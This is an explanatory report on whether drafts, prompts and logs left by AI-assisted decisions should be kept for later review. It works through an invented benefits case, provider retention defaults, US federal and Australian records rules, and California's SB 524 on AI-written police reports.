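# Should intermediate AI drafts be kept as records for later oversight?

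## What an AI-assisted decision leaves behind

An intermediate draft is any version of a text that an AI system or a person produced before the final one. When people use generative AI to prepare a decision, they leave behind these drafts, the instructions they typed and the software's logs. Much of this material is deleted automatically on a schedule set by a software company. The question is whether organisations should keep it for people who may later have to check the decision, such as auditors, courts, investigators and the person it concerned. Keeping it costs money, exposes personal data and may make officials more guarded, but without it, it can be impossible to tell how a mistake got into a signed document.

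In an invented case, a US federal benefits officer has to decide a claim that depends on the claimant's monthly income, which is $2,090 according to the file. The officer gives an AI tool three prompts (a prompt is the instruction, question or material a user gives an AI system) and gets three outputs, each a draft of the decision letter. All three drafts list the income as $2,900. The officer changes 12 of the 400 words in the last draft, misses the wrong figure and signs a refusal. Fourteen months later, the claimant appeals.

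### The material and where it sits

By the time the letter goes out, the decision has produced three prompts, three outputs, the officer's 12 changes, the signed letter and a log of the tool's use. The claimant's file already existed. There may also be a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write while working towards an answer and that users often don't see.

The file and the letter sit in the agency's own systems, as they would if the officer had worked without AI. The other traces are more scattered. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that AI systems leave, for use by criminal investigators. Those from everyday use include inputs, outputs, hidden reasoning, caches, log files and billing records, and they may sit on the user's device, on a server or on both. Staeves and colleagues also judge that established forensic techniques are enough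 to obtain these traces and work out from them what a user did. The investigator's main problem in the benefits case would therefore be whether any of the material still exists.

The officer's screen does not reliably show what has been kept. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Outlook, stores a copy of each prompt and response in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Compliance staff can search this folder, but the user cannot normally open it, and closing the chat window does not delete the copy. Google's retention varies by product. In June 2026, Google gave administrators the power to set retention rules for chats in its Gemini app and to block their deletion during a lawsuit (Google, 2026). The change did not cover the "Help me write" button in Docs and Gmail, because Google does not retain those exchanges in the same way. An officer who drafts in the Gemini app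 and a colleague who drafts inside a document may therefore leave quite different records of the same work.

Alongside the text there is usually an audit trail, a log of who used the tool, when and on what, which may or may not include the text itself. Microsoft says its Copilot log records the user, the time, the application, the files Copilot opened, and the model's name and version. In Microsoft's published example, the messages appear only as identification numbers, each marked as a prompt or a response. Such a log could be used to prove that the officer used Copilot on the claimant's file on a certain afternoon, but it would not contain the figure $2,900. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can leave a fuller log of their inputs, outputs, reasoning traces and tool use.

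The record of which 12 words the officer changed is the easiest part to lose. A word processor may keep an edit history, which records what changed between versions, who changed it and when. If the officer pasted the draft into a form and corrected it there, there may be no edit history. Comparing the third output with the signed letter would still show the changes, but not when they were made. Without the third output, a reader can't tell from the letter which words are the officer's and which are the tool's.

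### How long the services keep it

The retention periods below applied in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its guide for developers, Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Microsoft's documentation. An API lets a customer's own software send text to a model. An agency that had built its own letter-writing tool would probably use one.

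| Service | Default period | The benefits case at month fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes it, then up to 30 days | Still there unless someone deleted it |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Gemini app, work account | 18 months | Still there, with four months to run |
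| Claude for Work, saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Still there unless someone deleted it |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, prompts and responses | Usually until the user or a policy deletes them | Still there unless someone deleted them |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, audit log | 180 days | Gone |

Whether drafts survive depends more on how an officer accesses the model than on which model it is. An officer who used Claude through the chat product would probably still have the three drafts when the appeal came in. If the agency's own software had called the same model through the API, the provider's copy would have been gone for over a year by then, and the drafts would survive only if the agency had saved them.

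People other than the officer can change most of these defaults. Google lets an administrator shorten the 18 months to three, lengthen them to 36 or switch history off, in which case Google may still hold a conversation for up to 72 hours. Owners of a Claude Enterprise account can set their own period of at least 30 days, under Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Anthropic makes an exception for chats that its classifiers flag as breaches of its usage policy, and keeps their text for up to two years. All the providers reserve the right to keep what the law obliges them to keep.

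Zero data retention is at the far end of the range: the AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. An organisation has to negotiate this with the provider, and an individual user cannot switch it on. OpenAI grants it only to approved customers. It then excludes their content from its abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request from their software to store a response. The arrangement does not cover features that work by storing text, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, and OpenAI can withdraw a particular model from it after giving the customer written notice.

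Anthropic has gone further with its strongest models, the Mythos class. Since June 9, 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required that everything customers send to or receive from these models be kept for 30 days, even if a customer has zero data retention for other models. Its reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. Because the records are kept for only 30 days to detect misuse, they would not help with an appeal 14 months later.

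Zero data retention applies only to the provider's copy. An agency can forbid its provider to store anything and still save every prompt and draft in its own case system, so a claimant cannot tell from the provider's promise of zero retention whether the drafts exist.

### How AI drafts differ from a person's own

If the officer had typed the letter unaided, the earlier versions would show how one person's thinking changed. The AI drafts instead combine the officer's prompts with the tool's outputs. The prompts may show what the officer wanted. But 388 of the tool's 400 words in the third draft went into the letter unchanged, and some of them may give reasons that the officer never thought of and only skimmed. A colleague can later ask a human author what a sentence meant, but the tool will respond to that question with new text, which is not evidence of how the old text came about.

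An auditor also can't count on recovering the drafts by entering the prompts again. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. On commercial services it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on the same lab's work. A server processes each prompt in a batch with other customers' prompts, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can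 change the pick, and all the text after it may differ.

An AI model can give different outputs for the same request. Researchers at Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen family and got 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, now an old model, gave a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time. Organisations that run a model on their own machines can make it repeat outputs exactly, but this slows it down, by about 34 percent on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

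Differences between outputs don't always matter to the claimant, since two outputs can differ in a comma and agree on the income. An auditor who still had the prompts and the file could run them a hundred times to estimate how often the tool turns $2,090 into $2,900. That would be well worth knowing, but reruns could not establish what was on the officer's screen that day.

Even a rerun requires the old model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, shut down its interface for generating video on September 24, 2026. The auditor could find out which model version to request from Microsoft's audit log, but by default the entry expires about eight months before the appeal.

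Whoever configured an AI tool often decides whether its drafts are saved. Traditionally, people chose which typed drafts to save, although automatic saving in word processors had made this less true well before generative AI. Copilot saves copies in a folder that the officer may not know about. National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2026), written by the law firm K&L Gates, warns that other tools overwrite earlier text as the user refines it, or keep it only in logs that an administrator has to switch on. The officer in the benefits case might therefore never have decided to keep or destroy anything.

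A simple reply to these arguments is that organisations have never had to keep every word-processor draft. Axon, which sells AI software for writing police reports, has made the same comparison. People try out sentences and discard them, and their signature marks the version they answer for. K&L Gates similarly advises businesses that exploratory prompts and draft outputs generally need not count as business records if they do not inform a decision. The benefits case gives this reply some support, since the claimant can win the appeal without any drafts. To correct the refusal, the reviewer needs only to see that the figure in the letter differs from the one in the file.

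The reply is much weaker for the third draft than for the first two, because that draft informed a decision and was very nearly the decision itself. K&L Gates itself notes that AI material can become a business record when employees rely on it or build it into other records. The comparison with word processors also assumes that the signer composed the text and so knows what is in it. A signed letter doesn't show whether an officer who changed 3 percent of it checked the rest carefully or didn't read it.

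### What a rule has to settle

People discussing AI drafts often treat three questions as one: whether to create a record, how long to keep it, and who may see it. In *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, make nearly the same distinction, asking which parts of the material should exist, for how long and under whose control. Each question can be answered separately. For example, the benefits agency could save every draft, let only its appeals staff open them, and destroy them after two years under a retention schedule (an approved rule on how long an organisation keeps a class of records before it may destroy them). The fear that journalists will read half-formed drafts is a reason to restrict access, but it does not by itself show that the drafts should never exist. If the concern is a breach of personal data,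 that is a better reason to keep drafts for a short period than to keep no record. Which of these materials legally count as "records" is a separate question that depends on the definitions in law.

Ramsden and Loring accept that an archive may be empty because a sound policy called for deleting the drafts. They object when an organisation cannot explain whether it excluded the material on purpose, deleted it on schedule, left it with a vendor that will not return it, or lost it while under a duty to preserve it. Under the default settings in the table, many agencies could be unable to explain which of these happened.

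An agency could follow one of three rules. If it kept everything, it would have all the prompts and drafts when the appeal arrived, along with every idle question its staff had typed into the tool. If it kept only the final text, it could correct the claimant's income from the letter and the file, but it could not tell whether the wrong figure came from the officer's prompt or from the tool, so it would not know whether to look for the same error in other people's letters. It could instead keep some drafts according to risk, such as those behind any refusal of benefits but not those behind a reworded email. Both law firms lean towards this third rule. However, it requires someone to sort the material before anyone knows where the mistakes are, and the officer would be the wrong person to do that because they had read the third draft and found nothing wrong with the income.

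## How public-records law treats drafts

Public-records laws have long governed which documents, including drafts, government agencies must keep, and archivists now apply the same laws to AI. An agency first decides whether a document is a record and, if it is, looks up how long to keep it. A US federal agency may delete a non-record as soon as staff no longer need it for reference, but it may delete a record only under an approved retention schedule. The drafts in the benefits case could lawfully be deleted either as non-records or, if they are records, when their scheduled retention period ends.

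### The Federal Records Act

The Federal Records Act governs US federal agencies, while state and local bodies follow state laws. The Act's basic provision, section 3101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, requires the head of each agency to make and preserve records that adequately document the agency's decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The records must also contain enough information to safeguard the rights, both legal and financial, of the government and of anyone whom the agency's work directly affects, such as the benefits claimant.

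Section 3301 of the U.S. Code, *Definition of records*, sets two conditions for a record. Someone must have made or received the information under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the agency's decisions and other activities or because the data in it are informative. The format is irrelevant, and since 2014 the definition has expressly included digital information. A prompt that an officer types at work is plainly made in the course of public business. It is much less clear whether the prompt is appropriate for preservation, and federal regulations leave that to the agency's judgment.

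*Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to keep preliminary drafts and rough notes as records if they meet both of two conditions. The draft must have been circulated or made available to employees other than its creator for an official purpose, such as approval, comment or action. It must also contain unique information, such as substantive comments, that helps explain how the agency made or carried out a decision. A draft that its author showed to nobody fails this test, even if it is revealing, as does a widely circulated draft that differs from the final version only in punctuation.

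Keeping only drafts that someone else saw is a sensible filter for typed drafts, since an unseen page could not have influenced anyone else. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles administration for the US Defense Department, applies this filter in a guide to working papers. Under the guide, staff should keep annotated drafts about high-level decisions, but they may discard drafts about routine operations and drafts with only editorial changes. A draft about refusing one person's benefits would count as routine under this rule, so staff could discard it even though the decision is important to that person.

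The circulation condition is hard to apply to AI drafts. If a junior colleague had written the refusal letter and sent it to the officer for approval, the draft would have reached an employee other than its creator for an official purpose. When an AI tool writes the same letter, the answer depends on who counts as the creator. If it is the officer, who typed the prompts, nobody else saw the draft. But the officer could also be described as the first reader and approver of a text the tool produced, which is much closer to the junior colleague's case. The regulation dates from 2009 and does not settle the point, but under it an agency that cannot clearly determine whether material is a record should treat it as one.

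### The memorandum of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, the US National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies how to apply the Act to AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* begins from the position that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. What people then do with the material may create one. An agency should consider whether it:

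- used the material in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- shared it with others
- integrated it into its own systems
- had control over it
- must keep it for business or legal reasons.

The Archives offers these as circumstances to weigh and does not specify how many are enough.

One argument for starting there is practical. In May 2026, the US government had more than 3.4 million AI users under its bulk purchasing deals, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If every exchange were a record, agencies would have to find a records schedule covering even idle questions before deleting them.

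The National Archives gives two scenarios. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform early questions for a white paper, with logging switched on in case she needs the answers again. She then changes topic and never uses, shares or saves the answers in an agency system. Her questions and the answers are likely non-records. In the second, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, extracts that person's log and uses it to investigate, the log becomes a federal record.

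The benefits letter falls between these two easy scenarios, because the officer used the output but there was no investigation. Neither scenario involves an AI draft that becomes an official document, although the memorandum lists writing first drafts as a common federal use of AI. Its examples also do not settle whether such a draft is a record. Outputs are likely records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. Results that nobody acts on and some uncirculated preliminary drafts are likely not records.

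Audit trails are treated similarly. A log that an employee keeps only to refresh her own memory is a personal file. A log covering all of an agency's staff is not a federal record merely because it exists, but it would become one if the agency captured it and used it in official business. A log's status can therefore depend on what someone does with it later. This is a problem for the claimant, because an agency could let its Copilot log expire as a non-record long before the appeal gave anyone a reason to open it.

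Under the memorandum, material that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains on its servers is also not necessarily something the agency has received, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use. The Code of Federal Regulations has a broader rule for contractors. Data created for the government's use are federal records if they fall under the government's legal control. An agency whose contract gives it control over its employees' saved chats might find it hard to argue that those chats were never its records, and the Archives' phrase "not necessarily" leaves room for counting them as records.

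The memorandum's exemption for commercial AI programs applies to the software itself. An agency does not have to archive ChatGPT, because it neither wrote the program nor significantly modified it. FedScoop reported this correctly, but Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* made the memorandum sound more permissive than it is, reporting that "uses of" commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not federal records. The mistake matters because most federal employees who draft with AI presumably use commercial products, and on that reading their drafts would fall outside the Act whatever they were used for.

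Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Under the memorandum, saving a prompt or an output in an agency system is part of what makes it a likely record, so an agency that saves nothing has less to account for. Unsaved material can still be "appropriate for preservation", but each agency decides that for itself. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, has the legal power to decide what is a record and bind every agency to that decision, but the memorandum leaves "principal responsibility" with each agency.

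### When an agency may destroy a draft

If the agency accepts that the third draft is a record, it needs a records schedule before it can delete the draft. For drafts, the memorandum points to the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which applies across the federal government. Item 020 of the schedule covers intermediary records, the Archives' term for records used to create a later record. The memorandum's two-sentence summary of this item is looser than the schedule.

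| | The memorandum's summary | Schedule 5.2, item 020 |
|---|---|---|
| Which records qualify | Those used to create a later record | Those that exist for the sole purpose of creating a later record |
| Further condition | None given | Nobody needs them for a legal or fiscal duty, or to start, support, assess or give evidence of a decision |
| When the agency may destroy them | When the later record exists | When the final record exists or business use has ended, whichever is later |

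An agency that followed only the summary could delete all three drafts as soon as the officer signed the letter. Under the schedule, it would first have to ask whether anyone needed them as evidence of the decision, and then keep them for as long as they had a business use. Where the two differ, the schedule governs, because the memorandum itself confirms that agencies may dispose of AI records only under an approved schedule. An agency that relied on the summary could therefore destroy a record without authority. The Archives approved this schedule in January 2023, and the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2023) contains the same conditions, which a records officer could find by looking up item 020.

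The schedule's history helps explain why AI drafts are hard to fit into it. In its drafting papers, the National Archives (2016) described intermediary records as those "that need to exist only long enough to create a subsequent or final record". Its *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) now lists examples including dictation recordings, rough calculations and paper forms from which staff have typed all the significant information into a database. Once the later record exists, it holds everything useful that was in the earlier one.

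The same is true of the third AI draft if only its words matter, since nearly all of them are in the letter. But if someone wants to know which words came from the tool, that information is lost with the draft. The FAQ can be read either way. Item 020 covers drafts that nobody intends to use further, that lack significant changes or annotations and that the agency does not need to document its business. It does not cover early versions containing information, "such as comments or annotations demonstrating decision making", that the final record lacks. The third draft has no comments or annotations, but it shows which words came from the tool, and the letter does not. The FAQ dates from 2023 and was probably not written with that kind of information in mind.

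### The benefits case under the US rules

The agency probably has no legal duty to keep the first two drafts and could delete them that afternoon. The officer neither signed them nor showed them to anyone, so they fail the circulation condition in the working-files regulation, and under the memorandum they look like results that nobody acted on. An auditor might object that the officer's later prompts responded to these drafts, but the memorandum does not clearly treat that as acting on them.

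The third draft, by contrast, is likely a record if the officer saved it in the agency's system before editing, because the officer used it in official business and relied on it for a decision. But an officer might just as easily copy the text from a chat window into a letter template and correct it there. The agency would then have the letter but no separate draft, and the original output would remain with the provider, where the agency may never have "received" it. Two officers could therefore do the same work with only one of their drafts counting as a record. The copy that Copilot puts in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox is harder to classify. It is in an agency mailbox, but no employee chose to save it there, and the memorandum does not mention such copies.

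Given this uncertainty, a careful agency would follow the regulation on doubtful material and treat the third draft as a record. It would then consider item 020. The draft existed only to produce the letter, so it meets the "sole purpose" condition. The dispute would be over whether the draft provides evidence of decision-making. The agency could argue that the signed letter gives the decision and its reasons, and that nobody needs an earlier copy of the same words. The claimant's lawyer could reply that the letter gives the wrong income without showing whether the officer or the tool introduced the error, and that the source of the error is evidence of how the agency decided.

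If the agency is right, it may destroy the draft once the letter exists and the draft has no further business use. It could decide that handling appeals is a business use and keep the draft until the time for appealing has passed. The schedule allows this but sets no minimum period. If the lawyer is right, item 020 does not apply and the agency has to find another schedule. Under the memorandum, saved outputs follow whatever schedule fits their content, so the agency would probably keep the draft as long as the letter.

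The prompts raise the same problem and matter just as much, because the officer may have typed $2,900 into one of them. They are likely records if the officer saved them in an agency system and used them for an official purpose, not just for personal convenience. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, labeling them personal would not change their status if they were used in public business.

By month fourteen, the letter should still exist, but the prompts and drafts may not. Under US records law, the agency could plausibly justify deleting all of them, though it would also have a plausible reason to keep the third draft. Whether they survive will mostly depend on the software's settings and on whether anyone made a deliberate choice. A litigation hold would override the schedule, but only if the agency expected a lawsuit while the drafts still existed.

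### Australia's "major drafts"

The first of these arguments does not arise in Australia. According to the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, AI content that a national government agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record under the Archives Act 1983, whether or not anyone circulated it. Agencies may still destroy much of it as "normal administrative practice", which lets them discard low-value material that no records authority (the Australian counterpart of a retention schedule) requires them to keep.

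The Australian advice likens most outputs from everyday work to rough drafts or initial notes, and staff can discard most prompts when they no longer need them. But an agency may treat outputs as "major drafts" if they support high-value records, concern high-risk or sensitive matters, or help someone reach a decision. It should keep these if they contributed significantly to the final record or provide evidence of the decision in it. It should also keep an output that is the main evidence of what the agency did, particularly where people accepted the text with little or no intervention.

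In the benefits case, the third draft easily meets these conditions. It supported a decision, supplied almost all of the letter and went out with 3 percent of its words changed. According to a note from the National Archives of Australia, even an output for a routine record may count as a major draft if it was good enough to need little work before it became final, so the third draft may qualify even if the agency considers refusal letters routine. The agency could probably discard the first two drafts, unless the third built on them substantially.

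The agency decides, based on the risk and importance of the matter, whether the prompts must be kept with the major draft and clearly linked to it. If the software cannot save the prompts, staff should at least note the sources of the input in the record's metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. Under the advice, if an agency's own risk assessment shows that it needs the prompts as evidence but it cannot keep them, it may have to reconsider whether AI is appropriate for the task. The American memorandum has no equivalent.

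The advice doesn't set a retention period in months, because that comes from the records authority for that kind of work. An agency that kept the draft as evidence for a refusal would have little reason to destroy it while the claimant could still appeal, so the draft and probably the prompts should be available at month fourteen. This assumes that someone moved them into the agency's records system, since AI tools generally lack proper functions for managing records. It also assumes that the agency applies the advice conscientiously, because the advice leaves a great deal to "risk-based" judgment. An agency that wanted to avoid the work could classify its refusals as routine and their drafts as minor, and keep very little.

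The American and Australian archives differ most sharply over drafts that people barely edit. The U.S. National Archives' FAQ gives a draft without significant changes or annotations as a standard example of something an agency may destroy, whereas the Australian advice treats a draft that needed little work as a candidate for keeping. The American position made sense when the person who signed a letter had usually written it, or had received it from a colleague who could explain it. A near-identical earlier version then added almost nothing. When the draft comes from an AI, however, the similarity shows how little of the letter came from the officer, so the Australian rule for these drafts better suits how people now produce documents.

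### Washington State and King County

Washington State defines public records as broadly as Australia does, but its agencies can end up keeping as little as U.S. federal agencies do. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) counts an exchange with a generative AI tool, including both input and output, as a public record if it relates to public business, whether or not anyone circulates it. The companion sheet, *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), bases the retention period on a record's content and function. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, from MRSC, a non-profit that advises the state's local governments, notes that no retention schedule yet exists specifically for generative AI. Agencies therefore have to fit each exchange into a category written for something else.

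King County, which includes Seattle, keeps Copilot Chat exchanges for 30 days under its *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026). The county assumes that most of them are transitory, meaning they have only short-term value, and it lists "drafting and editing" as a transitory use, along with brainstorming. Other uses have longer retention periods, such as two years for developing internal reports, three for communications with the public about complaints or requests, and six for developing policies and contracts.

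The county warns staff that the 30-day setting is not the same as the legal retention period. If an exchange belongs in one of the longer categories, the employee must open the chat, copy each prompt and each result separately into another document, and file that document before the 30 days are up. Exporting to Word saves the result but not the prompts. If an employee wrongly assumes that a chat is transitory and does nothing, the county loses it.

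If the benefits officer worked under these rules, the letter would probably fall under the three-year category for communications with the public. The drafts would most naturally count as drafting and editing, and would be deleted a little over a month after the officer wrote the prompts. The officer could decide that the third draft belonged with the letter and save a copy before then. But the officer believed the letter was correct, so would have had no particular reason to do so.

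Other Washington guidance differs on which AI material staff must keep. The University of Washington tells staff that inputs and outputs can count as transitory drafts, and that anyone who needs to retain them must save them outside the AI platform. Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, a law firm's note for the state's ports, compares prompts to browser history, which staff need not retain. But once an employee uses an output, under the note's reading, its content determines how long to keep it. That reading follows the State Archives' principle more closely than a blanket assumption about drafts does, and it would make the third draft more likely to last until the appeal.

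The broad definition still lets members of the public request the exchanges during the 30 days they exist, but the benefits drafts would be gone long before month fourteen.

### The rights of the person affected

The US rule can also be judged against its own purpose, which includes protecting the rights of people directly affected by an agency's activities. The Code of Federal Regulations makes this protection part of every agency's duty to create adequate records. The National Archives ends its quotation of section 3101 before the words about these people, but it later lists protecting their rights among the things agencies' policies on AI materials "must accomplish", alongside scrutiny by Congress and the documentation of decisions.

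The rule protects the claimant's own money reasonably well without the drafts, since the letter and the file are enough to correct the refusal. Section 3101 also refers to the information "necessary" to protect people's rights, which is a lower standard than everything that might help. A defender of the memorandum could fairly conclude that an agency with a complete file and a reasoned letter has met that standard.

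The defence is less convincing for other claimants, whose letters may contain the same error and who may not have noticed it or appealed. Without the prompts and drafts to narrow the search, the agency would have to check every letter against its file, at considerable expense. The intermediate material is most likely to matter for the rights of people who do not yet know that something went wrong.

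The claimant also has no say in which drafts and logs become records, because under the memorandum that depends on whether staff save, share or use them. By the time an appeal shows why a draft was worth keeping, the agency may have lawfully deleted it.

The National Archives addresses this problem in its memorandum, using an example about staff who answer freedom-of-information requests. They use AI to search agency files, and the agency may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration. The National Archives therefore suggests that an agency may require staff to save the search prompts in each case file before anyone challenges the search. An agency that refuses benefits can foresee appeals just as easily, so it could save the prompts and the last AI draft with every refusal without a change in the law.

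## Laws that require AI drafts or logs to be kept

Public-records law largely lets each agency decide whether to keep an AI draft. A few newer laws are more specific. Since January 1, 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft that an AI tool writes of a police report for as long as they keep the report itself. The European Union's AI Act requires logs of what certain AI systems do, but the logs need not include any of the text. The history of the police law is better documented because Axon, which makes the most popular report-writing tool, had deliberately designed the tool to save no drafts and then had to change it.

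### How Draft One turns a recording into a report

Axon is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police departments, and its tool Draft One writes police reports from the audio those cameras record. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically, software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The tool then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes in reply. A language model combines the notes and the transcript into a narrative. Unless the department chooses otherwise, the model writes in the first person, as the officer.

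The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One processed the audio and ignored the video. The draft therefore omits a suspect's gesture or the smell of alcohol unless someone mentioned it aloud or the officer adds it. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft has a bracketed placeholder that the officer has to deal with before submitting.

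The officer then edits the text and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can require officers to change a minimum share of the words. The finished narrative goes into Axon's records system or is copied and pasted into another company's. By default, Draft One is disabled for felonies and for incidents with an arrest, but a department can enable it for both.

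Some of these tools' mistakes are harmless because they are obvious. *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (Fedore, 2026) describes a Utah case in which a body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and an AI tool wrote a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Plausible mistakes are much harder to catch. *SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes an AI note-taker that recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned the pine needles in their yard.

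A mistake like that can do a lot of damage. The California Public Defenders Association told the committee that prosecutors who file charges usually rely almost entirely on the police report and do no investigation of their own. The report also affects later testimony. Keith Nachbar, a defence lawyer in Wyoming, pointed out to Fedore that officers reread their reports before they testify, often months after the event. An officer who no longer remembers whether a suspect reached toward his waistband or into it will take the answer from the report, even if the software supplied it.

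### Why Draft One saved no drafts

When Axon's Draft One was new, it saved neither its first draft of a report nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system worked on the text in a browser tab and lost the draft when the tab closed. At a roundtable about the product, someone asked an Axon product manager whether people could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. The manager replied that Axon deliberately did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

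EFF publicised this answer in July 2025, along with an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public-records requests to police departments. EFF concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. For any given report, Draft One's audit trail showed only that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. If the officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time.

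Departments also had trouble identifying which reports involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each one ended with a disclosure that staff could search for. When the police department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, Axon exported the list from its own internal tracking of Draft One use. The 2026 manual describes a report that shows Draft One use across a department, so this problem seems to have been fixed.

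EFF wrote its account as an opponent of any police use of AI to write reports. But its central finding is hard to dispute, because Axon's product manager had told potential customers the same thing.

Axon made three arguments in its defence. First, it compared AI drafts with word-processor drafts. EFF answered that a typed report comes from one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the officer's work with that of Axon's software, and so amounts to two records. Second, Axon argued that its design avoided "extra copies floating around". This argument is stronger, since police reports are full of personal details about victims and witnesses, and a department has good reason to want one official copy in one system. But it would justify strict control over a saved draft more easily than it would justify saving no draft. Third, Axon pointed to safeguards such as the placeholders and the signed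 statement. These make the officer responsible for the report, but a signature can't show who wrote a particular sentence.

When an officer's testimony contradicts the report, it matters whether the officer or the AI wrote the disputed sentence. In its review of 2025, EFF warned that an officer caught lying on the stand could blame the AI, and that this would be hard to disprove without the draft. An honest officer needs the draft too, because if the AI invented the sentence and the officer overlooked it, the draft is the best evidence that the officer did not make it up.

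### What California's SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, and it became section 13663 of California's Penal Code. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Every law enforcement agency has to have a policy under which any report written wholly or partly with AI names the program, carries a prominent disclosure and bears the signature of the officer, who verifies that the facts are true. The law then adds two duties to keep records:

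- The agency must retain "the first draft created" for as long as it retains the official report.
- For the same period, it must maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report.

The official report is the final version that the officer signs. The first draft is "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". An agency would have difficulty arguing that a draft containing the officer's own notes was not produced "solely" by AI and so need not be kept. The law expressly covers tools that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative, and every draft from such a tool contains what the officer said.

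The law is narrow in other ways. It applies to tools that automatically draft police narratives from camera recordings or dictation, so it probably does not cover an officer who asks a general chatbot to tidy up a typed paragraph. The section does not require the agency to keep the officer's prompts or notes, or the footage itself, though the audit trail must identify the footage. It also does not set a penalty for losing a draft or specify who is entitled to see one.

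Some summaries of the law overstate what it requires. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note, tells agencies to retain all drafts and record who made edits. Neither duty is in the enacted version, although both appeared at some stage of the bill. Brian Marvel, president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a lobbying group for police unions, said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* that the original bill would have made agencies keep every AI-generated draft, including interim and final versions. By July 2025 the bill required them to keep only the first draft, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still considering an audit trail that named anyone who changed a report. The enacted text omits that item. An agency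 that followed LCW's note would keep more than the law requires, which is safer than keeping too little.

### Why the first draft may be the wrong one

Keeping one draft is much simpler than keeping all of them, and it is enough if the officer generates a single draft and then edits it by hand. Anyone can then compare the draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed. EFF welcomed the law because it expected judges, defence lawyers and auditors to be able to see easily which portions the officer wrote.

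The comparison becomes unreliable once there are several AI drafts. Suppose a first-draft rule had applied in the benefits case, and the first two drafts had given the correct income of $2,090 before the third changed it to $2,900. The agency would have kept the first draft and the letter. A reviewer would see the correct figure in the AI draft and the wrong one in the letter the officer signed, and would naturally conclude that the officer had introduced the error. In the case as described, all three drafts contain the wrong figure, so the first would show that the error predated the officer's edits, but not whether the officer had typed $2,900 into the prompt.

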